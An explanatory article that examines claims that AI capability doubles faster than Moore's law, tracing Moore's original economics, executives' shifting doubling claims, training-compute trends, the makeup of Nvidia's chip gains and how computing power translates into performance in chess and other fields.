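# Doubling rates of AI capability compared with Moore's law

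## Moore's law, and the claims that AI doubles faster

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, which has been about two years since 1975. It is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, and engineers and investors have used it for half a century as a yardstick of fast technical progress. Since 2024, some executives and journalists have said that artificial intelligence (AI) doubles faster, every six or seven months in some versions and every three or four in others.

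Moore counted the components on a chip. People who say AI doubles faster may be measuring the computing power that companies put into AI, the work a chip does per watt, how much of a given service a dollar buys, or the ability of the AI systems themselves. Whether the comparison with Moore's law is fair depends on which quantity they choose.

A model, such as the one behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is a program whose behavior comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, so that its outputs fit the data better. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions on which researchers score models.

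### What Moore counted

In 1965 Moore directed the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which are whole electronic circuits on a single piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained how the cost per component depends on the number of components in a circuit. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more parts, so the cost per component falls almost in proportion. But each added component is another place for a defect, and past a certain size so many circuits fail that the cost per component rises again. In any given year, the cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular size, which in 1965 was about 50 components per circuit.

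Moore called that cheapest size "the complexity for minimum component costs". He estimated that it was growing by roughly a factor of two per year and saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. At that rate, the circuit with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He calculated that these would fit in about a quarter of a square inch of silicon, since manufacturers had already reached the precision needed to fit 250,000 components in a square inch.

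The law in its first form was therefore about economics, measured in number of components, rather than about the largest or fastest chip anyone could build. Moore also predicted that by 1970 the manufacturing cost per component would be a tenth of what it was in 1965, though people quote this forecast far less often.

In the Scientific American interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore recalled that he had no real sense of how precise the doubling rate was, and that his argument did not depend on precision. He wanted to show that complex chips would become the cheapest way to buy a component. The industry then followed the curve more closely than he had imagined.

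Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) confirmed that complexity had roughly doubled every year and broke the growth down by cause. Sixteen yearly doublings amount to about a 65,000-fold increase from the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component, to a 16,384-bit memory device of 1975. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had increased density 32-fold, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", as engineers had learned to use less of the surface for insulation and wiring and more for components.

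Moore lowered his forecast because the memory device of 1975 wasted so little space that he expected at most another fourfold gain from clever design. Chip area and line width could go on improving as before. He wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the 1970s. His figures fit this well, since a 640-fold gain over sixteen years is a doubling about every 21 months. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* also attributes the change to his newer data, which included more microprocessors, a type of chip somewhat less dense than memory.

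### Where the 18 months comes from

The doubling time people quote most often for Moore's law is 18 months, but Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) traces the number to a rough calculation by Dave House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel. According to an archived encyclopedia article, *Moore's law*, House started from the revised rate, under which the number of transistors doubles every two years, and calculated that chip performance would double about every 18 months with no increase in power consumption.

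House had changed the quantity as well as the interval, from transistor count to performance. Engineers can count the transistors on a chip and agree on the number, but performance depends on which program the chip runs, how well that program is written, and whether the buyer cares about speed, electricity or price. Most comparisons with AI start from this looser version of the law, in which "performance" doubles every 18 months, and this makes it easy to use an equally loose measure for AI.

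### How well the law has held

Live Science's *Science history* reports that the two-year rate held for years after 1975, and mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors. Going from 65,000 components in 1975 to 4 trillion in 2024 takes almost 26 doublings in 49 years, or one about every 23 months, which is close to the two years Moore proposed in 1975. However, a single record-breaking chip is weak evidence for a trend, particularly as Moore based his original trend line on the cheapest chips, not the biggest.

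Part of this regularity was deliberate. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a page on the law's fiftieth anniversary, semiconductor companies came to treat the forecast as a benchmark they had to meet to keep up with competitors, which made it self-fulfilling. Some historians find the record less regular than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) compared praise of the law as a stable measure with its actual performance, and pointed out that Moore had revised the rate after only ten years.

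The present pace is harder to determine. TechSpot wrote in January 2025 that the law had shown signs of slowing in recent years. In a March 2026 keynote, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI-chip company Nvidia, said that "Moore's Law has run out of steam" (Huang 2026, *Transcript*). Nvidia sells what Huang recommends in its place, so the remark is weak evidence on its own. Whatever its exact rate today, Moore's law is distinctive because it tracks a physical count that kept doubling for decades, through many generations of machinery, at a pace not far from the one Moore named.

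### The arithmetic of doubling

If a quantity doubles every T months, then in t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Setting t to 12 gives the yearly multiple:

yearly multiple = 2^(12/T)

For a doubling time of 24 months, the exponent is one half, and the quantity grows by a factor of the square root of two, about 1.4, each year. Conversely, a quantity that grows m-fold in a year has a doubling time, in months, of 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of m, so tenfold yearly growth means a doubling every 3.6 months. A price that falls tenfold a year halves at the same rate.

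| Doubling time | Multiple in one year | Multiple in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 1.4 | 32 |
| 18 months (House) | 1.6 | about 100 |
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 2 | about 1,000 |
| 7 months | 3.3 | about 145,000 |
| 6 months | 4 | about 1 million |
| 3.6 months | 10 | about 10 billion |

The last column shows why small differences in doubling time matter so much. A quantity that doubles every six months doubles three times as often as one that doubles every 18 months, so its total growth over any period is the cube of the slower one's. Over ten years, the slower quantity grows a hundredfold and the faster one a millionfold. An error of a few months in an estimated doubling time therefore does little harm to a one-year forecast but makes a ten-year forecast useless.

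All of this assumes a constant rate. A single leap, such as a chip 35 times better than the one before, has no doubling time unless we know how long it took and that leaps of similar size came before it.

### When "twice as much" means something

The formula can be applied to any numbers, but doubling is meaningful only on some kinds of scale.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items on it. Geologists, for example, rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10 according to which scratches which. A mineral ranked 4 will scratch one ranked 2, but it is not necessarily twice as hard, and the step from 2 to 4 need not be the same size as the step from 4 to 6.

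An interval scale gives order and equal steps. Temperature in degrees Celsius is the standard example. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same amount of warming as going from 20°C to 30°C, and each step is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, they are about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is higher by less than 4 percent. The ratio between two Celsius temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero, and the freezing point of water was chosen for convenience.

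A ratio scale has order, equal steps and a true zero, meaning that zero is the absence of the quantity. Length, weight, money, duration and the number of components on a chip all have ratio scales. Changing the unit multiplies every value by the same constant, so ratios stay the same. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimeters. Moving the zero adds a constant to every value, which changes the ratios. The ratio (20 + c)/(10 + c), for example, can take nearly any value, depending on c.

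The same problem arises with an index of AI ability. Suppose the best score on such an index rises from 100 to 110 to 120 in successive years. If the designers had set the zero 90 points higher, the same test results would give scores of 10, 20 and 30, and someone could truthfully report that the score doubled in the first year. An interval scale can show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, but a doubling time on it is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary.

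A doubling claim requires a measure with a true zero, but a true zero is not enough to establish the claim. Training compute has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model took twice as many operations to train as another, but this does not show whether the model is twice as good at anything.

### Nadella: performance, capacity, capabilities

The six-month figure comes most often from Satya Nadella, chairman and chief executive of Microsoft. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024) and Channel Futures' *Nadella at Microsoft Build* report that he used it at the company's Build conference in 2024. He said that Moore's law had a doubling time of maybe 15 or 18 months, whereas now there were "these things that are scaling every six months or doubling every six months", but he did not specify what the things were. He attributed the pace to scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers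 have found between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs.

In Berlin on October 24, 2024, Nadella (2024) called these laws an empirical observation, like Moore's, and spoke of "performance doubling every six months". At Microsoft's Ignite conference in Chicago on November 19, Nadella (2024) said that performance doubled every 18 months under Moore's law, then added, "With AI, we've now started to see that doubling every six months or so." Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite* put the full stop in a different place, which made the 18 months an earlier rate for AI. Its headline also used "AI capabilities" where Nadella had said "performance".

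Within weeks, the quantity said to be doubling had changed again. In Bangalore in January 2025, Nadella (2025) spoke of a "doubling of capacity every 18 months" that had sped up to every six months. He outlined the history behind it, starting with deep neural networks from 2010, then graphics processors, then perhaps the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which spreads its calculations efficiently over many chips. In an undated report by IT-Online, he applied the figure to technology overall, including computing power and the use of data and algorithms. He made the strongest version of the claim on Microsoft's earnings call of April 30, telling investors, "Model capabilities are doubling in performance every six months" (Microsoft, 2025). He credited several scaling laws that compound one another.

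A doubling of capacity is a different claim from a doubling of model capabilities. Capacity would mean computing power, which has a true zero and which anyone with the right records could check. The Bangalore history of networks and processors fits that reading, and it resembles the trend in training compute that OpenAI published in 2018. Model capabilities are what the models can do, and on the earnings call Nadella gave no test, index or unit for them, so nobody can confirm or refute the six-month figure.

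His appeal to scaling laws does not fill the gap. Unlike Moore's law, which describes how a count grows over time, a scaling law relates performance to resources and does not include time. It gives a doubling time only if someone also establishes how fast the resources grow and shows that performance keeps pace with them.

### Altman: the price of a given level of AI

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a narrower claim in his February 9, 2025 blog post "Three Observations". He wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI falls about 10x every 12 months", and added, "Moore's law changed the world at 2x every 18 months; this is unbelievably stronger" (Altman, 2025).

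Altman's comparison uses a clear quantity, price, which is on a ratio scale, and "a given level" in principle holds the quality of the product fixed. The halving time is 3.6 months, compared with House's 18. Altman used the popular misquotation of Moore's law, but it happens to be about right for costs. Moore forecast in 1965 that a component would cost a tenth as much after five years, which is a halving almost exactly every 18 months. Of all the comparisons with Moore's law, this one comes nearest to comparing like with like, because both quantities are costs.

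To illustrate his rule that prices fall tenfold each year, Altman wrote that the price per token (a token is a short piece of text, the unit in which AI companies bill) dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. His rule would give a drop of about 32-fold over that year and a half, so the drop he cites is nearly five times as large as the rule predicts. The example also compares two different models, and the price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs for a job. Researchers have measured how far prices have fallen for a fixed result.

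In the same post, Altman made a claim about intelligence that is compatible with Nadella's only if the two men meant different things. He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If resources double every six months, their logarithm rises by the same amount every six months, so intelligence grows linearly and has no constant doubling time. Altman drew that conclusion himself, writing of "linearly increasing intelligence" whose value to society rises far faster than the intelligence does. He wrote this as head of OpenAI in February 2025. In April, Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, told investors that capabilities were doubling twice a year.

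### Huang: chips, systems and "Moore's law squared"

Huang's claims mostly concern hardware. In January 2025 he told TechCrunch that "our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law" and that Nvidia's AI chips were 1,000 times better than those of a decade earlier, according to TechSpot. He attributed this to Nvidia designing the chip, the system around it and the software together, which lets it improve all of them at once.

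A thousandfold gain in ten years is a doubling about every 12 months. That is faster than the two-year rate, which gives a 32-fold gain over the same period, and House's rate, which gives about a hundredfold. It matches the rate Moore published in 1965. TechSpot and Slashdot's *Nvidia's Huang Says His AI Chips Are Improving Faster Than Moore's Law* describe Moore's law as a doubling every year and then report that a thousandfold gain outpaced it, although ten yearly doublings give a 1,024-fold gain.

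At the March 2026 keynote, Huang said that Moore's law would probably have made Nvidia's newer Blackwell system one and a half times better than its predecessor, Hopper, but that Blackwell delivered 35 times the performance per watt. He added that an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis had put the gain at 50 times. Performance per watt has a true zero, so ratios of it are meaningful, and it matters to data centers that cannot get more power. But the 35-fold gain applies to a particular way of running the machine, in the range of response speeds where Huang expects operators to earn most of their money. It also reflects far more than transistors. Elsewhere in the speech, he showed a system that went from about 700 tokens per second to nearly 5,000 after Nvidia updated the software on unchanged hardware, an improvement that a count of components would not capture.

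Another figure from the keynote shows how much the doubling time depends on what is counted. In a film that he narrated, Huang credited Nvidia with "40 million times more compute in just ten years", which would mean doubling in under five months. The film gives the company's 2016 machine 170 trillion operations per second and its 2026 rack 3.6 million trillion. That is about a 21,000-fold increase, or a doubling every eight months or so, and the rest of the 40 million must come from something else, such as counting many racks together. The older machine contained 8 processors and the newer rack has 72, so the gain per processor is about 2,400-fold, with a doubling time of nearly 11 months. Even that may overstate the improvement, because an "operation" on recent hardware often means arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers.

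The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO* reports that Huang also told Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that AI itself was moving much faster than Moore's law: "Arguably, easily Moore's law squared." He did not say what was growing at that rate. Taken literally, the phrase means half the doubling time of Moore's law. Huang put Moore's law at about a hundredfold per decade, which matches House's doubling time of 18 months. Its square is ten-thousandfold per decade, or a doubling every nine months.

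### The journalists: a Moore's law of tasks

The comparison with Moore's law that reached the most general audience uses a chart by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can finish with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In April 2026 Kevin Roose wrote a New York Times column about the chart, reprinted in The Star as *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Roose opens with Moore's chart and asks of METR's, "what would it mean if – like Moore's Law – its curve kept climbing?"

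Roose drew an analogy between the two trends without saying that either was steeper. He reported that the length of tasks an AI agent could complete had doubled roughly every seven months, and more recently every three to four. The only rate he gave for chips was in a description of Moore's law that is wrong in one respect. His column says that component density doubled roughly every year and that the law held for more than 50 years, but the yearly rate lasted only until about 1975. Had it continued from that year's 65,000 components, one of the largest chips of 2024 would have had about nine million times its actual 4 trillion transistors. The column also says that an AI agent could complete the tasks "reliably", which overstates a success rate of one in two.

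Other writers have treated growth in the length of tasks that models can complete as growth in ability. In a March 2026 newsletter, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that models were following something like a Moore's law of AI and seemed to be "doubling (at least) their ability to do complex and useful tasks" every few months. He warned that the vertical axis of the chart was complicated. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* stays closer to the measurement. It converts the seven-month doubling into growth in the time horizon of about threefold a year, and puts the newer rate at tenfold a year.

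Human working time is on a ratio scale. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, so a time horizon can literally double. This makes METR's trend more comparable to Moore's law than Nadella's claim about unnamed capabilities. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) cite Roose's comparison and object that METR's chart, unlike Moore's, does not plot a direct measurement of a physical quantity. Each point is a statistical estimate that depends on the choice of tasks and on the curve the analyst fits to successes and failures, and other analysts can criticize it and produce a better one. Whether a model with twice the time horizon has twice the ability is a separate question.

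### What each claim is about

The claims are about four things: inputs, efficiency, price and ability. Inputs are what goes into AI, such as chips and arithmetic operations. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of hardware or electricity yields. Price is what a customer pays for a fixed level of service. Ability is what a model can do, and is the only one without an agreed unit. The doubling times below are calculated from the speakers' own figures.

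| Speaker and date | What doubles | Doubling time | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | Components on the cheapest chip | 12 months | Input |
| Moore, 1975 | Components on a complex chip | 24 months, by about 1980 | Input |
| Nadella, November 2024 | "Performance" | 6 months | Unclear: efficiency or ability |
| Nadella, January 2025 | "Capacity" | 6 months | Input |
| Nadella, in Microsoft, April 2025 | "Model capabilities" | 6 months | Ability, with no unit |
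| Altman, February 2025 | Cost of a given level of AI (halves) | 3.6 months | Price |
| Huang, in TechSpot, January 2025 | Performance of Nvidia's AI chips | 12 months | Efficiency |
| Huang, March 2026 | Performance per watt | None: one 35-fold step | Efficiency |
| Huang, in The Decoder, undated | Progress in AI | 9 months, if "squared" is literal | Ability, with no unit |
| Roose, in The Star, April 2026 | Length of tasks a model can finish | 7 months, lately 3 to 4 | Ability, in human working time |
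| Thompson, March 2026 | Ability to do complex and useful tasks | A few months | Ability, inferred from task length |

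## Growth in the computing power used to train AI

Training compute is one of the easiest of the claimed doublings to check, because outsiders can often estimate it from details that developers publish. It has doubled about every five or six months, close to the rate Nadella gave for "capacity". About three-quarters of that growth comes from companies spending more money, and about a quarter from better hardware.

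### How researchers estimate training compute

There are two methods. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which contains the data and methods behind a 2018 analysis, has worked examples of both. The first method counts the operations directly:

operations = operations per training example × number of examples × passes through the examples

ResNet, an image-recognition model from 2015, needs 11.4 billion multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations, to process one image. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as processing it, because the computer must also work backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. The developers went through 1.2 million training images 128 times, so training took 11.4 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 128, or about 10^19 operations.

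The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. OpenAI usually assumed one third for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, trained for five or six days on two GPUs, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations per second. At one-third utilization, that gives about 5 × 10^17 operations, close to the 4.7 × 10^17 from the first method.

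OpenAI aimed to estimate training compute to within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough for a long trend, since a threefold error is only about 1.6 doublings and OpenAI was measuring growth of about 18. Recent models are harder to estimate because the leading companies publish fewer details. Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that public estimates for its models have typically been too high.

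### From OpenAI's 3.4 months to today's five

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. The original announcement, as quoted by the research group AI Impacts, gave the total growth as more than 300,000-fold and compared it with the 12-fold growth that doubling every 18 months would have produced. OpenAI later corrected the text, and an archived copy of its *AI and compute* (2018) gives a doubling time of 3.4 months and compares the growth with the sevenfold increase from doubling every two years.

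OpenAI's original arithmetic is sound. A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings, which take 64 months at 3.5 months each. That is close to the 61 months between AlexNet (September 2012), the first system in OpenAI's analysis, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero (October 2017), the largest. Over 64 months, doubling every 18 months gives 12-fold growth, and doubling every two years gives a little over sixfold.

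OpenAI's trend was based on only 15 systems, and the last one, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up by Alex Lyzhov, who found a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate of growth, it would have used more than 500 times as much.

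Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems and explained the conflicting estimates by splitting the systems into groups. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. After 2010, it doubled about every six months for most systems. From late 2015, large companies also trained a separate group of much bigger models, whose compute doubled about every ten months. A single trend line from the small models of 2012 to the largest models of 2017 is therefore very steep, while one that starts with the largest models is shallow. Sevilla and colleagues chose the members of the large group by intuition, justified the choice afterward, and were not confident in the division.

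Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, also treated AlphaGo Zero as an outlier. It excluded AlphaGo Zero and a sister program from its 2024 analysis because most of their compute went into simulating games. The compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 without the two programs, compared with 3.3-fold with them. Epoch AI's current table lists AlphaGo Zero at about a two-hundredth of the compute implied by OpenAI's figure of 300,000-fold growth, without explaining the difference.

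Early growth was fast even without that program. Based on the same table, Google's translation system GNMT used about 14,000 times as much compute in September 2016 as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is again a doubling every 3.5 months, but growth slowed after that.

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The 90 percent confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold growth a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

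| Analysis | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems, 1952 to 2010 | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Most milestone systems, 2010 to 2022 | 6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems, late 2015 to 2022 | 10 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010 to 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months |

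The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which the company xAI trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations and released in July 2025. That is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet just under 13 years earlier. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown about 80-fold over that period. The fivefold rate is an average over past years, and since the largest known run is from mid-2025, it is weak evidence about how fast compute grew in 2026.

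### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each factor in the hardware formula, using models released from 2018 on that were among the ten largest at the time. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Utilization rose by only about 1.1-fold a year in the 22 models with data, so Epoch left it out. Multiplied together, the three main factors give 3.6-fold growth a year, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth in compute itself, because each trend covers a different set of models.

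More chips account for about 40 percent of the growth in training compute, longer training for a third, and faster chips for just over a quarter. These shares are calculated from logarithms, which add when the factors multiply.

More chips, longer runs and faster chips all cost money. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar has risen only about 37-fold. We need the growth in performance per dollar to separate the effect of better technology from that of bigger budgets.

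Epoch AI measures the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the combined peak performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It found that the measure grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 (90 percent interval 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The growth rate is imprecise because it is based on three years of data with one big product change in the middle.

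### How much is hardware and how much is money

Suppose a developer's largest training run costs $10 million today and its compute grows fivefold a year, as in Epoch's trend. Each dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations every year, so the cost grows by a factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4, each year. The developer's largest run a year from now would cost about $34 million.

| | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
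|---|---|---|
| Operations in the largest run | 5 | 3,125 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49 | 7.3 |
| Cost of the largest run | 3.4 | about 430 |
| Moore's law, doubling every two years | 1.4 | 5.7 |

After five years the run costs about $4.3 billion. On a logarithmic scale, better hardware accounts for 25 percent of the growth and higher spending accounts for the other 75 percent. Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, close to the 3.4-fold calculated here, though the compute trend starts in 2020 and the price trend in 2023.

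If the developer had kept spending $10 million, it would have ended up with 7.3 times as many operations. This figure should be compared with the 5.7-fold increase under Moore's law, which does not depend on how many chips anyone buys. The 3,125-fold growth reflects both better technology and higher spending, so comparing it with Moore's law overstates how much the technology improved.

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law in the data of both OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues. We would expect this if researchers' budgets changed little while their chips got better. OpenAI thought the pace probably reflected both technical limits on how much compute a project could use and researchers' willingness to spend.

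Some of the growth attributed to money in this example also required technical progress, although that progress did not make an operation cheaper. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results in OpenAI's chart used between one and eight GPUs, since few researchers could train on many at once. Over the next two years, it became common for large results to use 10 to 100 GPUs, and new methods then made it possible to use more. Engineers had to learn how to divide a single training run among thousands of chips before paying for that many was useful.

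### What Huang's law measures

Nvidia's supporters have their own law for how fast AI chips improve. According to The Chip Letter's *There’s a new law going on and I think this is the future of computing*, the Wall Street Journal columnist Christopher Mims wrote in 2020 about "Huang's law", under which AI chips "more than double in performance every two years". Later versions of the law give a much faster rate. Merritt's *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, reports a thousandfold gain in ten years, the same figure Huang gave TechCrunch.

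Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained where the gain came from. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared chips from the K20X of 2012, with 3.94 trillion operations per second, to the H100, with 4,000 trillion, and split the increase into four factors:

- shorter numbers, about 16-fold
- instructions that do more work at once, about 12.5-fold
- smaller transistors, about 2.5-fold
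- skipping zeros, about twofold

These multiply to exactly 1,000. Smaller transistors, the kind of progress most people associate with Moore's law, account for a 2.5-fold gain in a decade, which on its own would be a doubling every seven and a half years.

The biggest factor is number precision. Arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits needs less circuitry and energy. In Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about an eighteenth of the energy of multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision fairly well, so Nvidia could move from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8.

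The next factor is specialized circuits. Before a chip does arithmetic, it must fetch and decode an instruction, which takes about 20 times as much energy as a simple multiply-and-add. Nvidia added circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction, and with one of these, fetching and decoding takes only 22 percent as much energy as the arithmetic. The last factor, skipping zeros, helps only if at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero, which is often not the case.

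Peak figures at different precisions therefore measure different kinds of work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of the law that Nvidia presented in 2024. Nvidia compared the P100's 19 trillion operations per second, using 16-bit numbers, with the B200's 20,000 trillion, using 4-bit numbers and skipping zeros. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling in under ten months. But halving the length of the numbers usually doubles performance, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of about four, and skipping zeros for another two. Without these factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or a doubling about every 14 months.

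That is still fast, but the growth from using fewer bits per number will run out. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and halving its length twice more would leave a single bit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found a steadier trend across 102 Nvidia data center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak performance doubled every 17 months with 16-bit numbers and every 20 months with 32-bit numbers. The 16-bit figure still includes one change of precision, because the oldest chips had no 16-bit circuits and the researchers used their 32-bit speed instead. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, doubled only about every three and a half years, so many programs cannot use all the extra speed.

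Prices also rose, by about 15 percent a year. Per dollar, 16-bit performance grew 41 percent a year, doubling almost exactly every two years. This is the measure closest to Moore's own, which was about cost, and by it AI chips have improved at about the pace of Moore's law.

### Why growth driven by spending can stop sooner

In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and pointed out that the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Spending on training had plenty of room to grow, but OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth this fast would soon reach the cost limit.

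Carey was right that the 3.4-month doubling would not last. If it had continued from the end of OpenAI's data, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used tens of thousands of times as much compute as Grok 4. Growth slowed to fourfold or fivefold a year but continued because companies were willing to spend far more on training than anyone had in 2018.

A budget cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $525 billion in five years, and Epoch AI estimates that all capital spending on AI is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Transistor counts could double for half a century because each new chip cost buyers about as much as the one before.

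Two of the sources of growth also have limits. The first is the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. Unless developers compensate with more chips, growth in training compute will then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

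Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown by taking a larger share of that supply, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Much of that growth depends on rising budgets, because performance per dollar improves only 1.49-fold a year.

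It is unclear when growth in training compute will slow. AI revenue could grow enough to pay for several more years of expansion. Hardware progress could also slow, particularly since Nvidia has already made most of the gains available from number formats with fewer bits. If spending stopped growing and chips kept improving at their recent pace, training compute would double about every 20 months.

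## What a doubling of computing power buys in performance

Training compute has doubled about every five months, but performance does not necessarily double with it. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, each doubling of computing power has added a roughly constant amount to performance. Altman described the same pattern for the intelligence of AI models. Doubling a language model's training compute lowers its error in predicting text by only a few percent.

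### Chess

Chess has one of the longest records of computer performance, and its rating system turns results into numbers. In the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, the difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings expect to score 50 percent against each other. A lead of 100 points raises the expected score to 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91 percent. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings, so Elo is an interval scale, and a program rated 3,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,500.

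In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions each program could examine per second, which reflects computing power used during play rather than in training. A tenfold increase in this computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or about 73 points per doubling. At that rate, if one of two equally strong programs moves to a machine twice as fast, it should score about 60 percent against the other instead of 50.

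The reason is how the programs search. With ten possible moves at each turn, each extra turn of looking ahead multiplies the work by ten, so looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six turns ahead means checking a million. If each extra turn also adds about the same playing strength, ratings will rise in a straight line while computing power grows exponentially. The chess record fits this well. Computing power grew 38 percent a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, and ratings rose by about 38 points a year.

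Some of the rise in ratings over those decades came from better programming methods, so a simple comparison of ratings with computing power overstates the effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern program could have played at world-champion level on an ordinary 1994 computer. However, the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, expected 200 points from a tenfold increase in hardware speed alone. That is about 60 points per doubling, so the figure of 73 is probably close.

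Neither figure can hold for the strongest programs. Most experts believe that a perfectly played game of chess ends in a draw. If they are right, no program can expect to score more than 50 percent against a perfect player, however fast its computer, so ratings have a ceiling. Programs near the ceiling draw most of their games against each other, and another doubling of speed adds only a few points, fewer than an average over sixty years of mostly weaker programs would suggest.

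### Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis in four other fields, each time fitting a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The gains per doubling below are calculated from their gains per tenfold increase.

| Field | Measure of performance | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
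| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecast | 0.33°F less | 0.1°F less | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to true structure, 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2 points | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | BP's drilling success rate | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

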